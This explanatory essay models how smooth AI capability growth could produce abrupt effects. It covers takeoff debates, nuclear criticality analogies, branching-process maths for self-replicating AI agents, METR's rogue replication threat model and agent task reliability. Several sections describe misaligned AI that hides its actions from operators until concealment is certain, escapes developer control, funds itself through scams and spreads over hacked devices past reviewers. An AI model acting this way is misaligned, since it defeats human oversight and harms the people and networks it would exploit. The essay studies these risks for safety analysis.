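# Continuous AI capability growth with discontinuous real-world consequences

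## How steady progress can have abrupt effects

The abilities of AI systems have so far grown fairly smoothly. METR, which tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, has measured roughly exponential growth for several years. The effects of those abilities on the world need not grow as smoothly, because some depend on whether a quantity has passed a critical value. Near that value, a small improvement in an AI system can have a large effect. People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have argued since at least 2008 about whether AI will have such abrupt effects and how much warning anyone would get.

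*Capability* is what an AI system can do, measured on a scale such as a test score or the length of task it completes. *Outcome* is what happens in the world as a result, such as the number of machines infected or attacks stopped. A *threshold effect* is a large change in outcome produced by a small change in capability near a critical value. Much of the argument about "sudden" AI is easier to follow once it is clear whether someone is plotting capability or outcome.

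Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives a toy example in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. The year it rises from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a third-tier journal about progress on some benchmark, but all of society changes the year it rises from 66 to 200. The growth rate is the same in both years, though people find the scale that makes it look steady only afterwards.

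### Steep is not the same as discontinuous

A curve can be very steep and still be continuous. Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) starts with two pictures of a cliff. One is the Heaviside step function, which jumps from one level to another. The other looks the same from a distance but passes through every intermediate value. Kulveit thinks that most disagreements about AI safety come from researchers' instincts about which cliff AI will resemble, and that single observations rarely change those instincts.

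Each intermediate point on the unbroken curve corresponds to an actual system, so at some point there will be an AI that has deceptive tendencies but is bad at deceiving. Kulveit imagines developers who, while training a large model, keep testing it on "tripwires", tasks that would reveal deception. The model cannot go from hopeless at deception to lethal in a single training step, so the developers can see the score start to rise faster, learn from the clumsy attempts, and slow down or stop. If the curve did break, they would "just jump off the cliff". Kulveit does not claim that continuity makes AI safe. People could align every individual system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

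One commenter asked whether it would matter that progress was technically continuous if a system went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that it would, because developers with fast enough oversight could still halt the training, and because something that learns so quickly probably had noticeable predecessors. The commenter expected that even two years would be wasted, because competition would rule out a pause. Another reader argued that, in practice, a continuous change is as bad as a discontinuous one once it runs faster than the OODA loop, a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

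That seems right in practice. Mathematically, though, the long-run result of a continuous system can be truly discontinuous in one of its parameters. An observer can therefore see either kind of cliff in the same process, depending on how long it has run.

### The case for smaller failures first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for gradual change in a 2018 essay on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so it comes first. A somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world, so the world will already be changing drastically before the most powerful systems exist. He therefore predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.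 He thought the basic argument had a good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to catastrophe in a long written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He says that whatever a world-ending prototype does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. If some system could "foom", or improve itself explosively, in a day, Christiano argues, then a system years earlier could have done it in a month and would have gone first. Likewise, AI would overtake human researchers at improving AI when it was about as fast as they are, not when it doubles its own ability every ten seconds.

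The philosopher Will MacAskill draws the safety conclusion more directly in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Rob Bensinger, 2025) quotes the review's central passage. MacAskill says people should ask whether humans can align a system slightly below artificial general intelligence, or AGI (that is, make its goals fit human interests), or control it, then whether humans and that system together can align AGI, and so on up. He thinks asking whether humans can align a strong superintelligence is the wrong question. On his view, each generation supplies labour for the work on the next and shows what the next will be like. He calls it "misguided" to say that a gradual increase in capability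 has little or no value.

Gradual progress can still be fast. MacAskill wrote in reply to Bensinger that he expects massive acceleration. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at current rates will fit into one year, and he gives perhaps 10–20% to a much larger acceleration. Christiano was never certain of a gradual takeoff either. According to Bensinger, he put 30% on a hard takeoff in 2018, and said in 2022 that he might move to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he later did.

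Clara Collier made a similar argument against the book in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, saying that slow and continuous progress would give humanity more than one real attempt at the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that what people now call slow is still remarkably fast, enough to leave effectively only one attempt. He added that many clear warning signs are arriving before that attempt, and that people are ignoring them.

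### The neutron comparison

Yudkowsky mostly accepts Christiano's first premise, agreeing that precursors nearly always exist if one looks hard enough. He disputes the second, that a precursor with most of the technology will have a good part of the impact. Christiano had remarked that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will precede AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

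The comparison comes from nuclear reactors. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases further neutrons, some of which split more atoms, while others escape or get absorbed. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines the factor, k, as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Below one, the reaction is *subcritical* and dies away. Above one, it is *supercritical* and grows. At exactly one it sustains itself. After n generations, a starting population has been multiplied by k to the power n, so 1,000 neutrons develop as follows:

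| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 1,001 |
| 100 | 905 | 1,105 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 10,000 | fewer than 1 | about 22 million |

The two piles are almost indistinguishable after one generation but very different after 10,000. For any given number of generations, the count is a continuous function of k, but that function gets closer to Kulveit's step as the generations pass. In the limit it is a step, with zero below k = 1 and unbounded growth above it, though in a real pile the growth stops when the fuel runs low or the pile breaks apart.

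How long this takes depends on the *generation time*, the average time between a neutron's start and the start of the neutrons it produces. According to training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), about ten million generations pass in one second. At that rate, the growth reaches the last row of the table in a thousandth of a second. In real reactors, a small share of the neutrons emerges seconds late, from the decay of fission products. This stretches the growth at k = 1.001 to something like a minute, which gives operators time to push in a control rod when the same k would otherwise leave them no warning.

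AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* separates two nuclear discontinuities that are often confused. The analogy concerns a single pile that goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive when somebody adds a little more material, which this report calls a threshold effect. The invention of nuclear weapons was a jump in capability. Nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent.

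*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, restates the argument. A supercritical pile contains no "superneutrons", only slightly more of the same uranium, and its neutron multiplication factor has risen smoothly from just under one to just over. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that METR's curve looks incremental, but they find little comfort in this because nobody knows where on the curve the thresholds lie. They also say the book's main claim doesn't depend on thresholds, since they expect AI that keeps improving to surpass humanity either way. In their view, thresholds only make it more urgent to act early.

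I find another of Yudkowsky's arguments, which doesn't involve chain reactions, more damaging to the hope that small failures will come first.

 

An AI that can conceal 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would probably catch it, but an AI certain of complete concealment can act. The gain in ability from 95% to 100% may be small, but it reverses the AI's behaviour. If a misaligned system reasons this way, the clumsy intermediate attempts that Kulveit's developers hope to study may never take place. Bensinger makes a related point with a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows steadily, but one day it is large enough for a coup, and tests of the general's loyalty before that day are weak evidence of how he will act after it.

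The neutron comparison is a counterexample to the general rule that smooth causes must have smooth effects. Showing that AI development has a similar critical point would require separate evidence.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main candidate for such evidence is human evolution. According to the book's website, human and chimpanzee brains have mostly the same parts, and the main anatomical difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Brains in the human line grew gradually, yet humans went to the moon and chimpanzees made no progress toward it. Alexander adds that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee also involved roughly a fourfold increase in neurons, but had far smaller consequences.

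Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, not for producing technology, and a trait that is not being optimized can change very fast once it starts to matter. AI companies optimize for usefulness all the time, so they should find easy improvements in usefulness early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its revenue leaps when somebody remembers, but few companies make that mistake. Yudkowsky replies that the reason for the leap does not matter. Evolution reached humans by adding a modest number of genes to something like a chimpanzee, so for some possible minds, a small change in design yields a very wide range of new abilities.

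Both can be right, because the example shows that a modest change in brains once had an enormous effect but is much weaker evidence about timing. Intermediate forms existed for about seven million years, among them *Homo erectus*, which spread over most of the Old World. If 500 million years of animal evolution are scaled to the history of AI since 1955, those seven million years become about one year, though Alexander calls the conversion forced and thinks the analogy deserves little weight. The book's website also concedes that AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so whatever change was a threshold for humans may not be one for AI.

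### Two objections to the analogy

A reader of the 2021 debate pointed out that a nuclear pile has two variables. The amount of fissile material, which does not multiply, sets the multiplication factor, and the number of neutrons grows explosively. The simplest models of self-improving AI have only one variable, intelligence, which acts on itself. The reader suggested fire as a better comparison, because a fire either has enough heat to keep going or it doesn't.

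Fire also has a threshold, so smooth causes can have abrupt effects even if the objection is right. But in a self-improvement loop, capability itself grows explosively, so anyone measuring it would eventually see the curve bend upward. The nuclear analogy fits better when the quantity that explodes is separate from capability, as in a population of AI programs that copy themselves. Each program's skill corresponds to the fuel and the number of copies to the number of neutrons, so the number of copies can explode while skill barely changes.

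Christiano raised the other objection in 2022, in reply to an ally of Yudkowsky. He argued that a feedback factor of one is not the important threshold, because AI research will cross it well before takeoff. He expected improvements to be feeding further improvements by then, but slowly by human standards, and thought people could estimate the speed of takeoff from the speed of AI progress while humans still drive it. The table's arithmetic partly supports him, since with one generation a month, a factor of 1.001 would take about 58 years to double anything. Crossing one matters a great deal if generations are short or the factor keeps rising, but hardly at all otherwise.

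The ally conceded that he and Yudkowsky had probably conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other critical thresholds. He still expected some threshold, perhaps one that nobody can foresee, like the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. Christiano asked whether anything in current machine learning looked like that, or whether the expectation rested entirely on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. That remains a fair question about general intelligence, but narrower outcomes are easier to check.

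### How sudden is sudden? The case of chess

Computer chess is a favourite example of steady progress with an abrupt effect because there are numbers for both. Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, says that chess engines improved by about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, yet a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later.

Elo ratings turn a difference in strength into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. For a player rated d points above an opponent, the expected score is

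E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 382 points. A score of 10% means trailing by the same amount. Going from 90% to 10% therefore takes about 763 points, or a little over 15 years at 50 points a year. Jones's figures are not quite consistent, because ten years at that pace would take the grandmaster from 90% to only about 34%. Either the engines gained faster in that decade or the percentages are rough.

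A change that takes fifteen years is gradual for a chess player. Even when the players are nearly equal and the decline is steepest, the grandmaster's expected score falls by only about seven percentage points a year. The decline looks abrupt compared with the previous eight years, when the score slips from 99% to 90% and the grandmaster still wins nearly every game. The S shape is also built into the formula, so chess illustrates how a steady rise can turn into a reversal but isn't independent evidence that other contests work the same way. The example also assumes that the grandmaster doesn't improve, whereas people who defend computer networks can use better AI too, which slows the change in relative strength.

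The same progress looks far more abrupt when measured by a different outcome. Ignoring draws, the grandmaster's chance of winning the majority of a 101-game match falls from 90% to 10% over roughly 90 points, which the engines gain in less than two years. The longer match averages out luck, so a slight edge in each game becomes a near-certain win overall.

Software is an example of how quickly AI's effects can grow. People who argue that AI could become dangerous abruptly point to coding agents, which they describe as somewhat useful in February 2025, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and as transforming the trade by November, with Claude Opus 4.5. Both descriptions are judgements rather than measurements, so the nine-month interval is approximate. Whether a change counts as sudden also depends on who has to respond to it and how long they need. A programmer has ample time to try a new tool in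 nine months, but that is very little time for a government to write a law.

### Where thresholds could lie

Three possible thresholds are specific enough to model, and in part to measure, without settling what general intelligence is.

Self-replication is the closest parallel to the nuclear pile. The replication rate, R, is the average number of working copies that one copy of a program makes before somebody removes it. The population dies out if R is below one and can grow if R is above one. A modest gain in an AI system's skill at breaking into computers could raise R from below one to above one.

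A developer may stack several safeguards, expecting each to stop attacks that get past the others. But if the same improvement in capability helps an attacker against all of them, the share of attacks that succeed can rise much faster than the attacker's ability to get past any one safeguard.

Defender capacity is the number of attacks, reports or software flaws that defenders can handle in a given period. A team that can handle 100 reports a week keeps up when 99 arrive, but its backlog grows by one report each week that 101 arrive.

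## Mathematical models of AI systems that copy themselves

Biologists and physicists have long used mathematics to model things that multiply, and most of it also applies to an AI system that installs copies of itself on other computers. Nobody has yet observed such a population growing freely, so there are no data to fit the models to. The models can still show how much the outcome changes when each copy gets slightly better at spreading, and which quantities researchers would need to measure.

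### Building R from its parts

The replication rate is a product of three factors:

R = a × s × w

Here a is the number of times a copy tries to copy itself in its lifetime, s is the share of attempts that produce a new copy, and w is the share of new copies that keep working long enough to make their own attempts.

Suppose a copy lasts five days and attacks four computers a day, so it makes 20 attempts (a = 20). If one attempt in ten succeeds and 45% of new copies keep working, R is 20 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9, and the population shrinks. Raising any one factor by about 11% would bring R to one. For example, each copy could survive about 13 hours longer, or the success rate could rise from 10% to a little over 11%. If all three factors rise by 4% each, R reaches 1.01. A more capable AI system would probably improve on all three, because the skills that get it into a computer also help it set up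 software there and hide it. Defenders can halve R by removing copies in half the time.

A lot depends on what counts as a copy. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts a new system only once it is active and able to help add more. Neither moving a model's weights (its trained parameters) to a new machine nor obtaining computing power is enough on its own. Experiments often use a looser standard. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models could break into a machine and install a copy. It scored a run as a success if the copy answered requests, and tested separately whether the copy could attack the next machine. Such a success rate is an upper limit on s × w for the machines tested.

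Crawley and Tanaka write the growth condition in a slightly different form. In each interval of average length τ, every system makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability q and then adds κ systems on average, while a fraction μ of the population disappears. The population N then follows

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ),

and grows when q is above μ/κ. Since a system lasts 1/μ intervals on average, it adds κq/μ systems in its lifetime, so this is the condition R > 1 in other symbols. If each success adds one system and a fifth of the population disappears per interval, the critical success rate is 20%.

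### The branching process

Averages don't show how chance affects the outcome while there are only a few copies. This is usually modeled with a *branching process*, which Francis Galton and Henry Watson worked out in the 1870s to study how surnames die out. In this model, each copy makes a random number of further copies, independently of the others and with the same probabilities.

Start with one copy. As with the neutrons, generation n has R^n copies on average. When R is below one, the average total over all generations, counting the first copy, is

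1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

The average outbreak totals 10 copies at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. A 10% increase in R therefore makes the average outbreak ten times as large, even though R is still below the threshold and every outbreak still ends by itself.

When R, the average number of copies each copy makes, is above one, the expected total grows without limit, but any particular outbreak may still die out. If a copy makes many attempts that each have a small chance of success, the number of copies it makes roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so its chance of making none is about e^(−R). At R = 1.1, about 33% of introductions end with the first copy.

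Let x be the chance that an outbreak from one copy eventually dies out. This happens if the outbreaks that its direct copies start all die out too, each of them also with chance x. For Poisson numbers of copies, this gives

x = e^(−R(1 − x)).

One can solve the equation by setting x = 0 on the right-hand side and repeatedly substituting the result back in. At R = 1.1, the first four results are 0.33, 0.48, 0.56 and 0.62, the chances that the outbreak has ended by the first, second, third and fourth generations. The results converge to 0.824, so one introduction has about an 18% chance of lasting growth. With ten separate introductions, the chance that at least one leads to lasting growth is 1 − 0.824^10, or about 86%.

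| R | Average total copies from one introduction | Chance of lasting growth, one introduction | Chance of lasting growth, ten introductions | Generations to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | shrinks |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0 | shrinks |
| 1.01 | no limit | 2% | 18% | 70 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 18% | 86% | 7.3 |
| 1.5 | no limit | 58% | over 99.9% | 1.7 |
| 2 | no limit | 80% | over 99.9% | 1 |

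The chance of lasting growth climbs gradually from zero as R rises above one, at first by about two percentage points for each 0.01 added to R. After a single accidental release, people could therefore easily fail to notice that R had passed one. Repeated releases make the threshold sharper. Releasing a worm a hundred times at R = 1.01 gives the same 86% chance of lasting growth as releasing it ten times at R = 1.1. The chances are lower if a few copies do most of the spreading, because most releases then start with a copy that doesn't spread.

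*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a paper on containing AI systems, tests the same mathematics on agents that start further agents. Each agent made eight requests to start another, and a reviewer approved each request with a fixed probability. None of the populations reached 100,000 agents when the average number of approvals per agent (R) was 0.9, but 21% did when it was 1.1. (The formula for eight requests gives 20%, slightly more than the Poisson figure, because the number of approvals varies slightly less.) An approval rule can therefore look strict and still fail to stop the population from growing. A reviewer who refuses 87% of requests still leaves R at 1.04. A fixed limit on the total number of agents contains the population whatever R is.

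### How long growth takes

Above the threshold, the average population doubles every ln 2 / ln R generations, or about 7.3 generations at R = 1.1. The doubling time in hours or months depends on how long a generation takes. Air and colleagues ran an experiment in which a model broke into three machines in turn, with each copy attacking the next machine. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per generation. At that pace and R = 1.1, a population would double every six and a half hours and grow from one copy to a million in five to six days. With a generation time of a week, the same growth would take nearly three years. The experiment measured generation time, not R, because each copy had only one vulnerable target.

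In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) consider small models spreading across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes, and expect a doubling time of days. That would be slow for a computer worm but fast for most institutions that would have to respond.

When R is close to 1, a few generations of data give little evidence of whether it is above or below 1. After five generations, 100 copies become 95 on average at R = 0.99 and 105 at R = 1.01, but chance alone moves the count by about 22 either way. *EVOMAL* (2026) applies a branching process to malicious code that coding agents pass on through a shared library. It notes the same problem in its own trials, where five rounds can be too few to show whether the code will die out or take over.

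### What the basic model leaves out

The first omission is that vulnerable machines run out. As copies infect them, R shrinks in proportion to the share that remains, so an outbreak that begins at R = 1.1 stops growing once it has infected about 9% of the vulnerable machines. New infections continue after that, but at a declining rate. In the standard epidemic model, where owners fix each machine after an infection, the share z that the outbreak eventually reaches satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz). That share is 18% at R = 1.1 and 2% at R = 1.01, the same as the chance of lasting growth, which satisfies the same equation.

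A finite supply makes the threshold less sharp, but not by much if the supply is large. With ten million vulnerable machines, 2% is about 200,000, compared with an average of 100 from one introduction at R = 0.99. The supply also may not be fixed, because an AI system can look for new flaws, whereas an ordinary worm relies on those its author programmed it to exploit. Zhou and Freeman add that an AI system could work out how to use unfamiliar devices by itself. They report that a nine-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

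The basic model also leaves out defenders' reactions. It gives the millionth copy the same chance of survival as the first, but a large outbreak attracts attention, and people then patch machines and block traffic. Crawley and Tanaka also hold the rate of loss constant, and suggest letting it rise with the population as a natural extension. Whether defenders react in time depends on the doubling time. *Reachability, Not Observation* notes that the time they have to react grows only with the logarithm of the population they will tolerate. Tolerating ten times as many copies gives them 24 more generations at R = 1.1, but only about two at R = 3. At R = 3, the populations that escaped typically reached 100,000 agents in 11 generations.

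Size and computing needs also limit how easily an AI model can copy itself. A classic worm can be a few kilobytes long, while a large language model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs expensive chips. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expected that moving so much data around a monitored company network would look suspicious, and one said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to feasibly copy itself. Copies can also slow each other down. Two that share a fully loaded chip each run at about half speed and make about half as many attempts. Smaller models avoid much of this but are generally worse at hacking, so the most dangerous model may be a mid-sized one rather than the most capable one.

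All of these omitted factors lower R as the population grows, so the basic model predicts whether an outbreak starts more reliably than how large it gets.

### When copies help one another

Cooperation has the opposite effect. Ecologists have known that some animals do better in company since the 1930s, when Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. In extreme cases a small population dies out where a large one would grow, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka suggest that AI agents could behave the same way.

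They treat the task of adding new systems as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Each extra level of depth multiplies the work by a constant, but also resolves a constant share of the cases that would otherwise fail. If N agents divide the search without duplicating work, the chance that their joint attempt succeeds is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the chance measured in a test with N₀ agents, and β is the *collaboration gain*. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035, which means that doubling the number of agents cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%. This weak effect is enough to put a threshold at about 463 agents. In terms of R, the population has 0.5 at 16 agents, 1 at 463 and about 1.4 at 10,000, although no individual agent has become any more capable.

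A laboratory that tested 16 agents would measure an R of 0.5 and might reasonably feel safe. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16. They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually and measure how success changes as they do.

Such measurements would have to be very precise. In the example, halving β would raise the threshold from 463 agents to about 13,400, and doubling β would lower it to 86. Yet at β = 0.035, going from 8 agents to 16 raises the success rate only from 7.8% to 10%, and detecting that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards would take more than two thousand runs at each size. The threshold also depends on capability, and would fall to about 244 agents if the 16 agents succeeded 12% of the time instead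 of 10%.

The result also assumes that one joint success adds new systems in proportion to the existing population, which may often be false. The assumption is plausible if the agents find a flaw that opens many computers and each agent can then use it. If a success instead adds a fixed 50 machines, for example, additions can't exceed 50 per interval, while losses grow with the population. At a loss rate of 20%, the population could not stay above 250. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy whose assumptions others should test, and say that it doesn't establish whether any current population is near a threshold.

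### Delayed neutrons

Nuclear engineers run reactors extremely close to a critical point every day. They can do this because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. For uranium-235, that share is about 0.65%, with an average delay of around 13 seconds, and the rest emerge almost instantly.

At a multiplication factor of 1.001, the instant neutrons alone multiply by 1.001 × 0.9935, or about 0.9945, so each burst of them dies away. The reaction grows only because the late neutrons keep starting new bursts, so it can grow no faster than they arrive. Growth by a factor of 2.7 therefore takes about a minute. If all the neutrons were instant, the same growth would take about a tenth of a second in an ordinary power reactor. Such a reactor slows its neutrons down, so each generation lasts around a ten-thousandth of a second instead of the IAEA's ten-millionth. Above a multiplication factor of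 roughly 1.0065, the instant neutrons sustain the reaction without the late ones, and the delay no longer keeps growth slow. Engineers call this point prompt criticality and design reactors to stay well below it.

An AI population could also have a slow component. Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.8 further copies by a fast route, such as breaking into poorly protected computers within an hour, and 0.3 by a route that takes two weeks, such as renting machines under a false identity. R is 1.1, so the population grows. But the fast route can't sustain growth alone, and a new copy sets off a burst of only 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 copies on average, including itself. Two weeks later, those five produce 1.5 copies by the slow route, each of which starts a new burst. The population therefore grows by half every two weeks and doubles in about 24 days. If better hacking raised the fast route's average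 from 0.8 to 1.1, the population would double in about seven hours.

R can therefore exceed one without an emergency, provided that the fast part stays below one. Defenders could aim for this by slowing every reliable way to spread. Identity checks on people who rent computers are one slow step, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) listed them among the obstacles that AI systems still could not reliably get past. The comparison with reactors is too optimistic in one respect, because an AI system or its user can look for a way around a slow step, for example by stealing an existing account, whereas physics fixes the delay of a neutron.

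### METR's model of rogue replication

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas is METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes. It describes a chain of steps rather than a set of equations. First, an AI model gets out of its developer's control, because somebody steals the weights, the developer publishes them, or the model copies them out itself. Agents running on the model then earn money, buy computing power and start more agents. They hide from the authorities, and eventually their population becomes large and durable enough to do serious harm.

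Clymer and colleagues looked for an obstacle that would reliably stop rogue AI agents from copying themselves, but found none. They estimated that the agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for business email scams, in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments. Sellers of computing power might refuse to deal with the agents, but the agents could use shell companies or buy gaming graphics cards, which by METR's estimate made up around a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI. They could also spread across many hidden clusters, and the authorities would probably fail to find most of these if the agents were competent.

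At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour each, $200 million would keep about 11,000 graphics processors running for a year. Here R is the surplus that a copy earns over its own running costs before somebody shuts it down, divided by the cost of starting another. A modest improvement in how well agents earn money could raise R above one, as could a modest improvement in hacking. But the scam market is finite, and agents that entered it would compete for the same victims, so R would fall back toward one as they multiplied.

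METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority, because it was unclear whether replication would contribute much to the harm rogue AI might do. Agents capable of all these steps could do a lot of damage without copying themselves first, and so could criminals using the same model. R measures whether a population lasts and grows, not how much harm it does, so a growing population of ineffective scammers may be less dangerous than one capable system in a sensitive position.

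Developers have also given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

The technical obstacles have shrunk. In September 2025, Grey and Segerie wrote that models failed to set up lasting copies of themselves or to get past realistic security. By May 2026, Air and colleagues had demonstrated their three-machine replication chain, though on machines they had deliberately left vulnerable. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote that small models might be able to replicate across household devices within months. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records objections that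 the experiments were simplified, with the controlling model running elsewhere, and do not show self-replication. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

This work strengthens METR's finding that no single step is a decisive barrier. It also adds a route that METR's argument about scams and shell companies did not depend on. A model that runs on hacked television boxes needs neither money nor a supplier, and closing one data centre would not stop it. METR's doubt about importance is harder to settle by experiment. None of the newer studies measures how long copies survive on networks whose owners are trying to remove them, and without that number nobody can calculate R, let alone the harm a surviving population would do.

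## Mathematical models of task chains and layered safeguards

Even if no single step would reliably stop rogue AI agents from spreading, the number of steps can still be an obstacle. An agent that is good at every step may rarely complete all of them, and a modest gain at each step can then greatly increase its chance of doing so. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who has to get past several safeguards.

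### How reliability compounds

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the chance of finishing is p^n.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 97% cuts the error rate by more than two thirds and raises the chance of completing a 20-step task from 12% to 54%. For small error rates, the chance of completing n steps is about e^(−n × error rate), so going from 10% to 90% overall success requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 22. Longer chains need lower error rates to reach the same overall success, but this factor stays the same. If the error rate halves every seven months, the change takes about two and a half years.

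The formula also assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. Suppose an agent with 90% reliability per step notices half of its errors and retries each of those steps once. Its reliability per step rises to 94.5%, and its success rate on 20-step tasks rises from 12% to 32%. Learning to notice errors can therefore help as much as reducing the error rate per step from 10% to 5.5%.

### The half-life model

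METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives success rates for tasks of different lengths, where a task's length is the time a human needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for how success falls with length. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each second. If h is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

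S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

so h is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, however, METR found that 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the measured rate was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or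 that the graph mixed people of different ability.

If the model is roughly right, an agent's 99% horizon is a seventieth of its 50% horizon. At the seven-month doubling time METR had measured, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. An outcome that requires an agent to be almost perfect would therefore come years after the first successful demonstrations.

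Later tests found evidence against a constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an analysis by Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve, in which an exponent of one means a constant failure rate and an exponent below one means a falling rate. The exponent was about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. Ord accepted the correction in 2026, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their failure rates fall as a task goes on.

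Zhao argues that this conclusion also goes too far, for a reason Ord had raised in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. Average success is then 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 45% squared, or 20%, on the two-hour tasks. By the one-hour mark, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks and mostly easy ones remain, so it appears to become more reliable as it works. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's, if shallow enough, is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

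Running the same task several times can distinguish these possibilities. If every task has a constant failure rate, succeeding in four out of four runs is as likely as succeeding once on a task four times as long, so the 50% time horizon for four straight successes should be a quarter of the horizon for one. Merlet Echavarría found it only about 2.4 times shorter in METR's data. In Zhao's model, this implies an exponent of about 1.6, which means the failure rate rises as the task goes on. Success on an individual task would then go from 10% to 90% in fewer than three doublings of the time horizon, instead of the four and a half that Ord's model implies. At seven months per doubling, that is about 19 months instead of 31. The average success rate across many unequal tasks rises more slowly than the success rate on any one of them.

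Even that calculation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The instructions for the longer task contained longer lists of numbers, and further experiments suggested that these lists caused most of the difference. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the opening steps of longer tasks.

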